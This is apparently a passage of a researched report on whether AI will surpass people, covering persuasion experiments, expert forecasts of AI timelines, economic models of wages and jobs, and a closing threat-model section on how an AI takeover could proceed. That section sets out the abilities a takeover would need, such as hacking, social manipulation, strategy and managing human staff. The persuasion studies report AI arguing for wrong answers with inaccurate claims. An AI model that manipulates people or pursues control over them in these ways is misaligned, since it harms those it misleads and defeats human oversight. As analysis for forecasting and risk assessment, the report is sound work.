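When Claude argued for wrong answers, it did about twice as much damage as the human persuaders, and the quiz takers lost money by believing it. In that limited sense, AI beat people at getting others to act against their interest. But the losses were small, and the quiz takers did not know they were doing so. Misleading someone about a trivia question is much easier than talking them into handing over their savings. The human persuaders also had no training. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, which suggests people were learning to distrust it.

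Comparisons with experts are closer. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested political messages on 4,955 Americans and found that GPT-4's were about as persuasive overall as those by professionals in persuasion, and more persuasive on some issues. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference between AI and people. Many of those studies used models that are now old, and written messages don't let the AI respond to the reader.

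In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with a model shifted people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a single message from it. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive set-up moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people whom no model had tried to persuade on that issue.

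Between 36% and 42% of the change remained a month later. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A trained human debater can't produce relevant claims as quickly, whether accurate or not, so people may be unable to match this advantage.

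But the experiment measured opinions, and people may change their opinion on a policy they rarely think about far more easily than they change their vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested views of candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Neither result shows people being persuaded to act against their own interests, since a voter may be right to change sides.

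Swindlers persuade people to act against their own interests, often after spending weeks gaining their trust. Gressel and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams. Participants exchanged messages for a week with a human operator and with an AI, then received a harmless request from each. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. This is the most realistic of these comparisons but one of the smallest, with only about two dozen participants. It tested whether people would do a favour for somebody they trusted when they had nothing to lose by it.

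The evidence therefore counts more against the persuasion half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than against the forecasting half, though nobody has tested the persuasion half exactly as they worded it. AI is clearly more persuasive in writing than motivated amateurs and about as persuasive as professionals. None of these experiments compares it with an experienced salesman or con artist when the other person has a lot of money at stake, and no ethics board would approve one that did. The best evidence on high-stakes persuasion may have to come from the police and banks, who see what happens when criminals replace their human staff with AI.

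## When experts and forecasters expect it, and why they differ

Published forecasts of when machines will outperform people in nearly all domains range from 2027 to the 2160s, and most can't be checked yet. Much of that spread arises because forecasters were asked about different milestones, or about the same milestone in different words.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Polls on the subject go back more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. About 18% wrongly expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years. The largest group, 25%, expected this to take more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 voters thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

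In Müller and Bostrom's poll, conducted in 2012 and 2013, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040. They defined HLMI as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and were mostly committed to building it. The 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors gave a median of 2050.

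Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys use the stricter definition of HLMI.

| Survey | Replies | HLMI means | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
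| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | the same | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | the same | 2047 | 24 |

Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions of this kind tend to land about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Two of these four predictions fit that pattern. As Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey*, the date moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022. Over the next year it moved by 13 years, probably in large part because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

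AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. Its write-up, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the answers as "sooner than we thought". The researchers replied before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

### Every task and every occupation

The same researchers expected the full automation of labour much later. Their median date was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 estimate is 69 years after their date for HLMI, even though a job seems to be just a set of tasks.

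Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the sets of questions. One is that only the HLMI questions told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap, because without that instruction, someone who saw a 10% chance of permanent disruption would name the year when their forecast assuming no disruption reached 56% instead of 50%, which is unlikely to be decades later.

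The other difference is the order of the questions. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably base their date for all occupations on that job, while people who read "every task" may picture an ordinary task.

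A strict reading of "all" pushes the date back a long way. Suppose machines have a 99% chance of mastering each of 100 occupations by 2060, and success in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that they master all 100 is only 37%, but the chance that they master at least 95 is over 99.9%. Real occupations have a lot in common, so the true difference would be smaller. Still, only a forecast for "all" depends on the single job that is hardest to automate.

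Some respondents may also have predicted when AI would be adopted, although AI Impacts told them to consider only whether it was feasible. Sarma and colleagues seem to read the question this way in their review, writing that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, but human researchers checked it, and if they could read the question this way, a busy respondent could too.

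Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the years when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others how likely it was within a given number of years. The second version produces later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts dates by ten to fifteen years.

Analysing the survey answers adds further uncertainty. To get one headline date, researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps involve judgement. Suppose somebody gives full automation a 5% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance within 50. A Weibull curve, which is a standard choice, reaches 50% after 101 years when fitted to those answers, while a log-normal curve reaches it after 131.

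### The forecasts of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, business leaders, economists and superforecasters. It asked whether and when a commercially available AI system would outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it happens by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

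Dropping that condition makes the date later. With an 80% chance overall, the unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their unconditional date is in the late 2050s.

Strictly, the institute asked when more than half the panel will *agree* that such a system exists. An expert who expected the system in 2045, but thought the panel would take another five years to agree, should have answered 2050. The institute has had trouble with this type of question before. After readers objected, it revised its account of an earlier survey, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had treated predictions of how panellists would vote as probabilities of the outcomes themselves. An expert can expect 30% of colleagues to choose an answer and still be certain that the answer is wrong.

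Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of these changes. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought it was at least most of a decade away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, had given even odds that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), he and his co-authors expect this in 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, had argued that the wait would be several decades, but in a debate on Patel's podcast he gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

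| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | the same | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI | likely in 2027 |
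| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both be right if AI replaces the researchers at Anthropic in 2027 but still can't fix a burst pipe in 2039. But the AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work conflicts with the panel's. Both leave out physical work, yet the project's members give at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give about 20% by 2039. The project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which explains only part of the difference.

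### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to extend a trend until it reaches some required level. Kokotajlo did this with METR's time horizons, using the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length was about an hour and a half in April 2026. The table extends it at a steady rate, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Horizon AI needs | If it doubles every 5.5 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
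|---|---|---|
| Three working years | October 2031 | April 2030 |
| One working year | January 2031 | October 2029 |

In early 2026, Kokotajlo changed both assumptions, moving from the top left of this table to the bottom right (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). His median estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His dates are earlier than the table's partly because he expects the trend to speed up.

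The required horizon is little more than a guess. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate from that.

A second method models how AI speeds up the research that improves it. The AI Futures Project built such a model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment. When they kept only the model's runs that matched this speedup, the median date for AI to replace human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

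Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When a measurement differs this much from a model's prediction, either could be wrong. If AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, its contribution falls from 1.7 times to below 1.5, and the case for 2027 weakens considerably.

Other models start from computing power. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and projects when somebody could afford it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median date as 2036 with the default inputs. Those inputs simply extend past trends, and Epoch's staff do not treat them as their overall view. Slower growth in spending on chips would make the date later.

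A third method is to predict from how similar cases turned out, without considering how AI works. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years, since 1956. Given that history, Laplace's rule, a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, gives a 50% chance of success within another 71 years, or by 2097. That estimate uses no information about what AI can do now. Someone who looks instead at how recent forecasts of AI test scores turned out will expect human-level AI sooner than the experts predict. Neither set of cases is obviously the right one to use.

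Most people in surveys rely on judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the institute's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Patel's date depends on whether progress in measurable AI research produces systems that can learn unmeasured jobs. Erdil's depends heavily on whether self-improvement takes off. He gives a 20% chance that it will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. If such a takeoff would also bring full automation by 2040, ruling it out would lower his estimate of the chance of full automation by 2040 from 50% to about 38% and move his median later.

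### How accurate their forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main exception. They were only slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

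The table includes some of Todd's cases and others that the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics: AI researchers' median about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by early May |
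| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026: superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a 2022 tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) called the result a surprise even by the standards of AI. The forecast for famous problems comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the median in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. So researchers had moved the date slightly later less than two years before it happened. The institute's panel did better, since its median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but that forecast also counted AI that only gave substantial help.

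Most of these misses concern mathematics, programming and sales. Todd also notes that forecasters mostly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. The record is a good reason to forecast earlier dates for tasks with checkable results, but a much weaker reason to do so for nursing or plumbing, where events have tested few of these forecasts.

The best-known forecast that erred in the other direction is the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own forecast, though Todd gives a similar range. *AI 2027* also has an added note saying that 2027 was its authors' most likely single year and that their medians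 were later. The most likely year can come well before the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, when early dates are more tightly bunched than late ones.

Accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't show whose long-range forecasts are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as people who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about when HLMI will follow.

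Sarma and colleagues say one of the field's weaknesses is that too few forecasts have been settled. Some early predictions have already failed, such as the 20-year forecasts in Michie's poll, but the dates in today's forecasts have not arrived, so nobody can check how reliable the forecasters' probabilities are. Sarma and colleagues also worry that forecasters may depend on the organisations whose future they are predicting, and that influential models get too little outside checking. Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Investors who expect AI to surpass humans in 2027 will pay for more chips, which brings the date closer. A government that expects the same might halt the work and make a sound forecast look wrong.

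## Would being outperformed put people out of work?

Machines that are better than people at everything could still leave work for people, because employers often hire a less able worker when the better one is busy. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires a secretary, since every hour spent typing is an hour away from surgery. Forecasts of mass unemployment usually assume instead that nobody will pay a person to do what a machine does better. The work left for people might pay very little, however, so displacement includes lost pay as well as lost jobs.

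### How a worse worker keeps a job

Suppose a town wants only two things, analyses and lessons.

| One hour of | Analyses | or lessons | Analyses given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of computing | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| A person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The computing is better at both. But the town gives up 2.5 analyses whenever the computing teaches a lesson, and only half an analysis when the person does. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in teaching.

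Suppose the town has one unit of computing and one person, and needs four lessons an hour. If the computing gives all four, the person can produce one analysis in that hour. If the person gives two lessons and the computing gives the other two, the computing has half an hour left to produce five analyses. The second arrangement gives the town the same number of lessons and five times as many analyses, so the person should teach.

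Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the person a living wage. If the computing rents for $60 an hour, a lesson from it costs $15. Nobody will pay her more than that for a lesson, so she can earn at most $30 an hour, half the price of the computing. If the rent falls to 60 cents an hour, she still has her comparative advantage, but she can earn at most 30 cents an hour, which is too little to live on.

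The machine is equally superior in both cases, but they differ in how scarce computing is compared with the work people want it to do. A better machine also lowers the limit on her earnings. If the same computing could provide 40 lessons an hour, she could earn at most a twentieth of its price.

Low pay matters less if prices fall too. At 30 cents an hour, the teacher can still buy two lessons with an hour's pay, as many as she could produce herself in that time. Her low pay is still a problem when she needs things that cheap computing can't produce more of, such as land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if something essential is scarce and investment can't quickly provide more of it, adding vast numbers of machine workers reduces what each extra worker can produce. Wages could then fall below what a person needs to live. The post puts the chance of this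 at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but adds that people could still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

### What happens to wages in economists' models

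In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. Labour and capital (including chips and robots) are interchangeable in the tasks machines can do, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

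Automation then has two effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks only people can do. But it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers their pay. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later. Labour stops being scarcer than capital once the automated share of tasks reaches

K / (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured by how much work each can do. With ten times as much capital as labour, that share is 10/11, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

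They simulate four futures:

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Keep rising |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many go quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

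After wages collapse, workers earn only as much as the return on a machine doing the same work. With the paper's starting values, that is about 64% less than they earned at the beginning, even though output in the 20-year scenario eventually grows by 18% a year. If minerals or land limit production, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, faster technological progress can raise wages again.

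In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about wages. He assumes that enough computing can replicate any human work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, and the number of people is fixed, so machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, just as in the town above, where the computing had to give some lessons because one teacher wasn't enough.

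An hour of a person's work can then earn at most

price of a unit of computing × units needed to replicate that hour.

For the teacher, this is half of one unit. Since computing power keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't, labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

Computing is still far from that abundant. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain does the equivalent of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Those computers could therefore do the work of between a thousand and a million people. But this comparison understates the risk to workers, because a program that translates contracts needs much less computing than a whole brain.

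Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy has to pay them at least as much. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, but the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's workers begin with no computing at all. Korinek and Suh's begin in an economy where machines already do 61% of tasks, which raises wages, and the collapse returns their pay to what they would earn with no automation. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if workers need other scarce resources, such as land, because a zone without AI would have to compete for them with the AI economy. He expects AI to ease such shortages.

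Neither model can produce unemployment, since both assume that wages adjust until everyone has work. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* drops that assumption and accounts for the difficulty of matching workers with jobs. Using American data, it finds one stable outcome in which productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23%, with half the loss in the first five years. In another, AI grows without limit and employment barely changes. The same economy could end up in either, so the model is better evidence that mass unemployment is possible than that it is likely.

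### Work that people may want from people

People may keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them or the law requires it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds professional sport and companionship.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep rising even when machines could do every task, as long as enough tasks are reserved for humans. The reserved share must be more than L / (K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. That is 9% when there is ten times as much capital as labour, and 1% when there is 99 times as much. A small share could therefore be enough, provided that people spend more on human services as other things get cheaper.

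Neither paper estimates how large the share would be. Judges, lawmakers and priests are a tiny part of the workforce. Sport can't employ many people either, because millions can watch the same match. Care and teaching could employ more, because giving someone an hour of undivided attention takes an hour of another person's time. Suppose everybody wanted five such hours a week from carers, tutors, coaches and the like. If each worker provided 35 hours, one person in seven would have a job of this kind. Roughly half of Americans have jobs today, so these jobs would replace a little over a quarter of the current ones.

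The preference for people may not last. Korinek and Suh suggest that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might be hard to justify leaving cases to humans. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His question is a strong one for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport, where people pay to see human effort. Much care work lies between the two. An old man may not mind a machine changing his sheets but still want a person to talk to.

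Customers also need money, so if most other wages collapsed, demand for human services would have to come from the owners of computing or from public funds. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

### From tasks to jobs to total employment

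AI can take over tasks without eliminating jobs, and can eliminate jobs in one occupation without reducing total employment. Suppose it takes over 30% of the work of building websites, so that each site needs 70% of the labour it used to. Prices fall and customers order more:

| Increase in orders | Change in website jobs |
|---|---|
| 20% | −16% |
| 43% | none |
| 100% | +40% |

If AI took over 99% of the work, customers would have to order 100 times as many sites to keep everyone employed. So the usual reassurance, that cheaper products create more demand, gets much weaker as AI gets closer to doing all the work.

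del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, add that new kinds of work can replace the old, though they found no academic study that tries to predict systematically what the new occupations will be. In their review of the evidence, demand for writing, translation and similar skills on online freelance markets fell by 20% to 50%. In Denmark, the effects on employment were smaller than 1%.

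Radiology is the best-known case of a job outlasting a prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news log that follows predictions about AI, summarises an August 2026 article as finding the job "transformed rather than eliminated". Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Their case is a good reason not to assume that a job will end because AI does well at its most visible task, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI did all of the job's tasks better than people.

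Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to move faster. AI Forecast Ledger also summarises a report on the company's abandoned effort to become "AI-native", which included plans to cut some teams by 60%. According to the report, AI agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions" and Meta had difficulty replacing people with them. This is evidence that the agents of the time were not ready, so we can infer little from it about what Meta would do with agents that were ready.

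### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the most closely watched employment study, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could do, and compare employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

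| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Firms hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell, so the current gap does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Base pay changed little.

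Several findings point towards AI as the cause of the gap, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it is. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, and the gap keeps widening. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and Britain.

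The main rival explanations are these:

- **Interest rates.** Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) puts more of the blame on the US central bank, which raised rates sharply in 2022. The Stanford estimate barely changes after an adjustment for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, but the measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that make goods.
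- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, so some decline was likely anyway. Of a fall of about 30 percentage points since the peak, about 13 only undid the boom.
- **Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18% to 9%. This could mean that graduates had other troubles, or that AI is best at what universities teach.
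- **The sample.** ADP's clients are larger than typical American firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in a national survey was about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

Studies of unemployment also find an effect, but a smaller one than the Stanford figure might suggest. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, examine why Americans have been leaving unemployment more slowly since mid-2023. Less exposed workers account for about half of the slowdown and exposed workers with a strong employment history for at most a third, so AI cannot be the main cause.

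Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They still found no significant rise when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the Stanford result if some graduates who would have become programmers took other jobs, because they would be missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation without being unemployed.

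### What full employment can and cannot show

Total employment shows no sign of collapse. In *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, Carbonaro (2026) reports that the American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) treats that fall as monthly noise and notes that 80.7% of people of prime working age had jobs.

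Office employment looks weaker. Irwin and Brown report researchers' estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the 1.5 million shortfall.

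These figures refute the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about a future in which machines do nearly everything better than people, because even the best AI model still fails most projects on the Remote Labor Index, and slow adoption delays the effects of what machines can already do. In Korinek and Suh's economic model, wages rise at first whether or not they later collapse, so several years of rising wages would be consistent with either outcome.

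Other measurements would distinguish the two futures sooner. If machines were replacing people rather than making them more productive, the hiring gap should spread from 25-year-olds to experienced workers, and labour's share of national income should fall. The most direct measure is the cost of buying an hour's worth of a person's work from a machine, which also sets the teacher's pay. If that cost is falling towards a few cents in an occupation and customers don't mind who does the work, high employment today doesn't mean the jobs are safe.

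## Does an AI takeover depend on superiority in nearly all domains?

In an AI takeover, AI systems would control humanity's future against human wishes. People who lose their jobs to machines can still vote, strike and change the law, but a takeover would make those powers useless. It could happen suddenly, as in a coup, or gradually, as people hand over one function after another until they can no longer take them back.

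A sudden takeover would require AI to be far better than people only at the few abilities that decide a struggle for power, and it could be very bad at other work, such as plumbing. A gradual takeover depends more directly on AI outperforming people in nearly all domains, because machines would have to replace people in most of the work that keeps economies, cultures and states running.

### The abilities a sudden takeover needs

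Bostrom's 2014 book lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to gain control. They differ in how quickly anyone can score an attempt and in how heavily success depends on predicting people.

| Ability | Use in a takeover | How soon an attempt gets a score | Dependence on predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Gaining the other abilities | Soon, for most changes to a model | Low |
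| Hacking | Controlling computers | Soon | Low, unless it involves tricking staff |
| Technology research | Developing weapons and robots | Minutes in a simulation, years in a factory | Low |
| Economic production | Earning money to buy what it lacks | Months | Medium, because of customers and rivals |
| Social manipulation | Winning allies and dividing opponents | Minutes for a favour, years for loyalty | High |
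| Strategy | Making a plan that survives opposition | Only once the plan has worked or failed | High |

Developers can train AI much more easily on the abilities near the top of the table. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports very strong hacking ability in two current models with their safeguards off, so AI can gain at least one ability on the list early. AI has no comparable lead near the bottom, where it roughly matches professionals at forecasting world events and at written persuasion.

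That weakness might not last. Bostrom expected an AI that was good enough at improving itself to acquire the other five abilities. Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another, since an army with vastly better weapons can win without predicting what its enemy will do. But an AI starts without an army, and it needs people to keep its computers running until robots can run mines, chip factories and power stations, so it has to manage people or wait.

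### Having enough of them at once

Some sceptics think only a tiny fraction of possible AI systems could defeat all of humanity, because a system would have to be close to the best at planning, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organisations. People practise all of these skills, but nobody is close to the best at all of them. The sceptics therefore expect some AI systems to attempt a takeover and fail, and they expect each failure to alert people and make the next attempt harder.

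The usual reply is that abilities in general-purpose AI rise together, since successive models have improved at most things, although very unevenly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that current models can match mediocre AI researchers and that their intuition is improving along with their other research skills. He expects later models to be far better than people at work with quick feedback and about as good as people at the rest of research. This is one expert's judgement about research, which is very different from politics.

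How much the reply matters depends on how many abilities a takeover requires. Suppose each of the six abilities has a 50% chance of reaching a decisive level by some date. In the middle row of the table below, general progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each ability has a 90% chance of reaching that level if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow.

| How the abilities develop | Chance of all six | Chance of two particular ones | Chance of at least one |
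|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.6% | 25% | 98% |
| Partly together | 27% | 41% | 73% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a takeover requires all six abilities, partial correlation among them makes an AI 17 times as likely to have them all. If any one ability is enough, correlation makes an AI less likely to have at least one, because successes tend to occur together.

The bullseye argument assumes something close to the first column. That assumption is probably too strict, because an AI could steal money instead of earning it, or pay people to do what it does badly. Several specialised systems could also cover the list together. But they would have to cooperate, and people would have other AI systems to help detect and stop them.

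### What an advantage in intelligence is worth

An AI could lead in all six abilities and still not lead by enough to take over. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that people owe their power mostly to one another and only slightly to individual intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar argument. The "x-risk" in Grace's title is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar size.

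An AI somewhat smarter than any one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it.

Grace allows an exception for work limited by what the best individual can do. A machine that solves a mathematics problem no human can solve has surpassed all of humanity on that problem. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 fit this exception. Building an army of robots is much more like the Manhattan Project, which relied on many people working together.

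The best answer to this argument is that AI systems can form a society too. A company can run many copies of a model, and Grace thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. The outcome would depend on how much thinking the AI systems do in total, and how much of it serves aims of their own. They can't take over the world if their total thinking amounts to slightly more than one von Neumann's, but they probably can if it amounts to that of a million human civilisations. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could do the work of a thousand to a million human brains, which is much nearer the low end, though the supply of chips is growing quickly.

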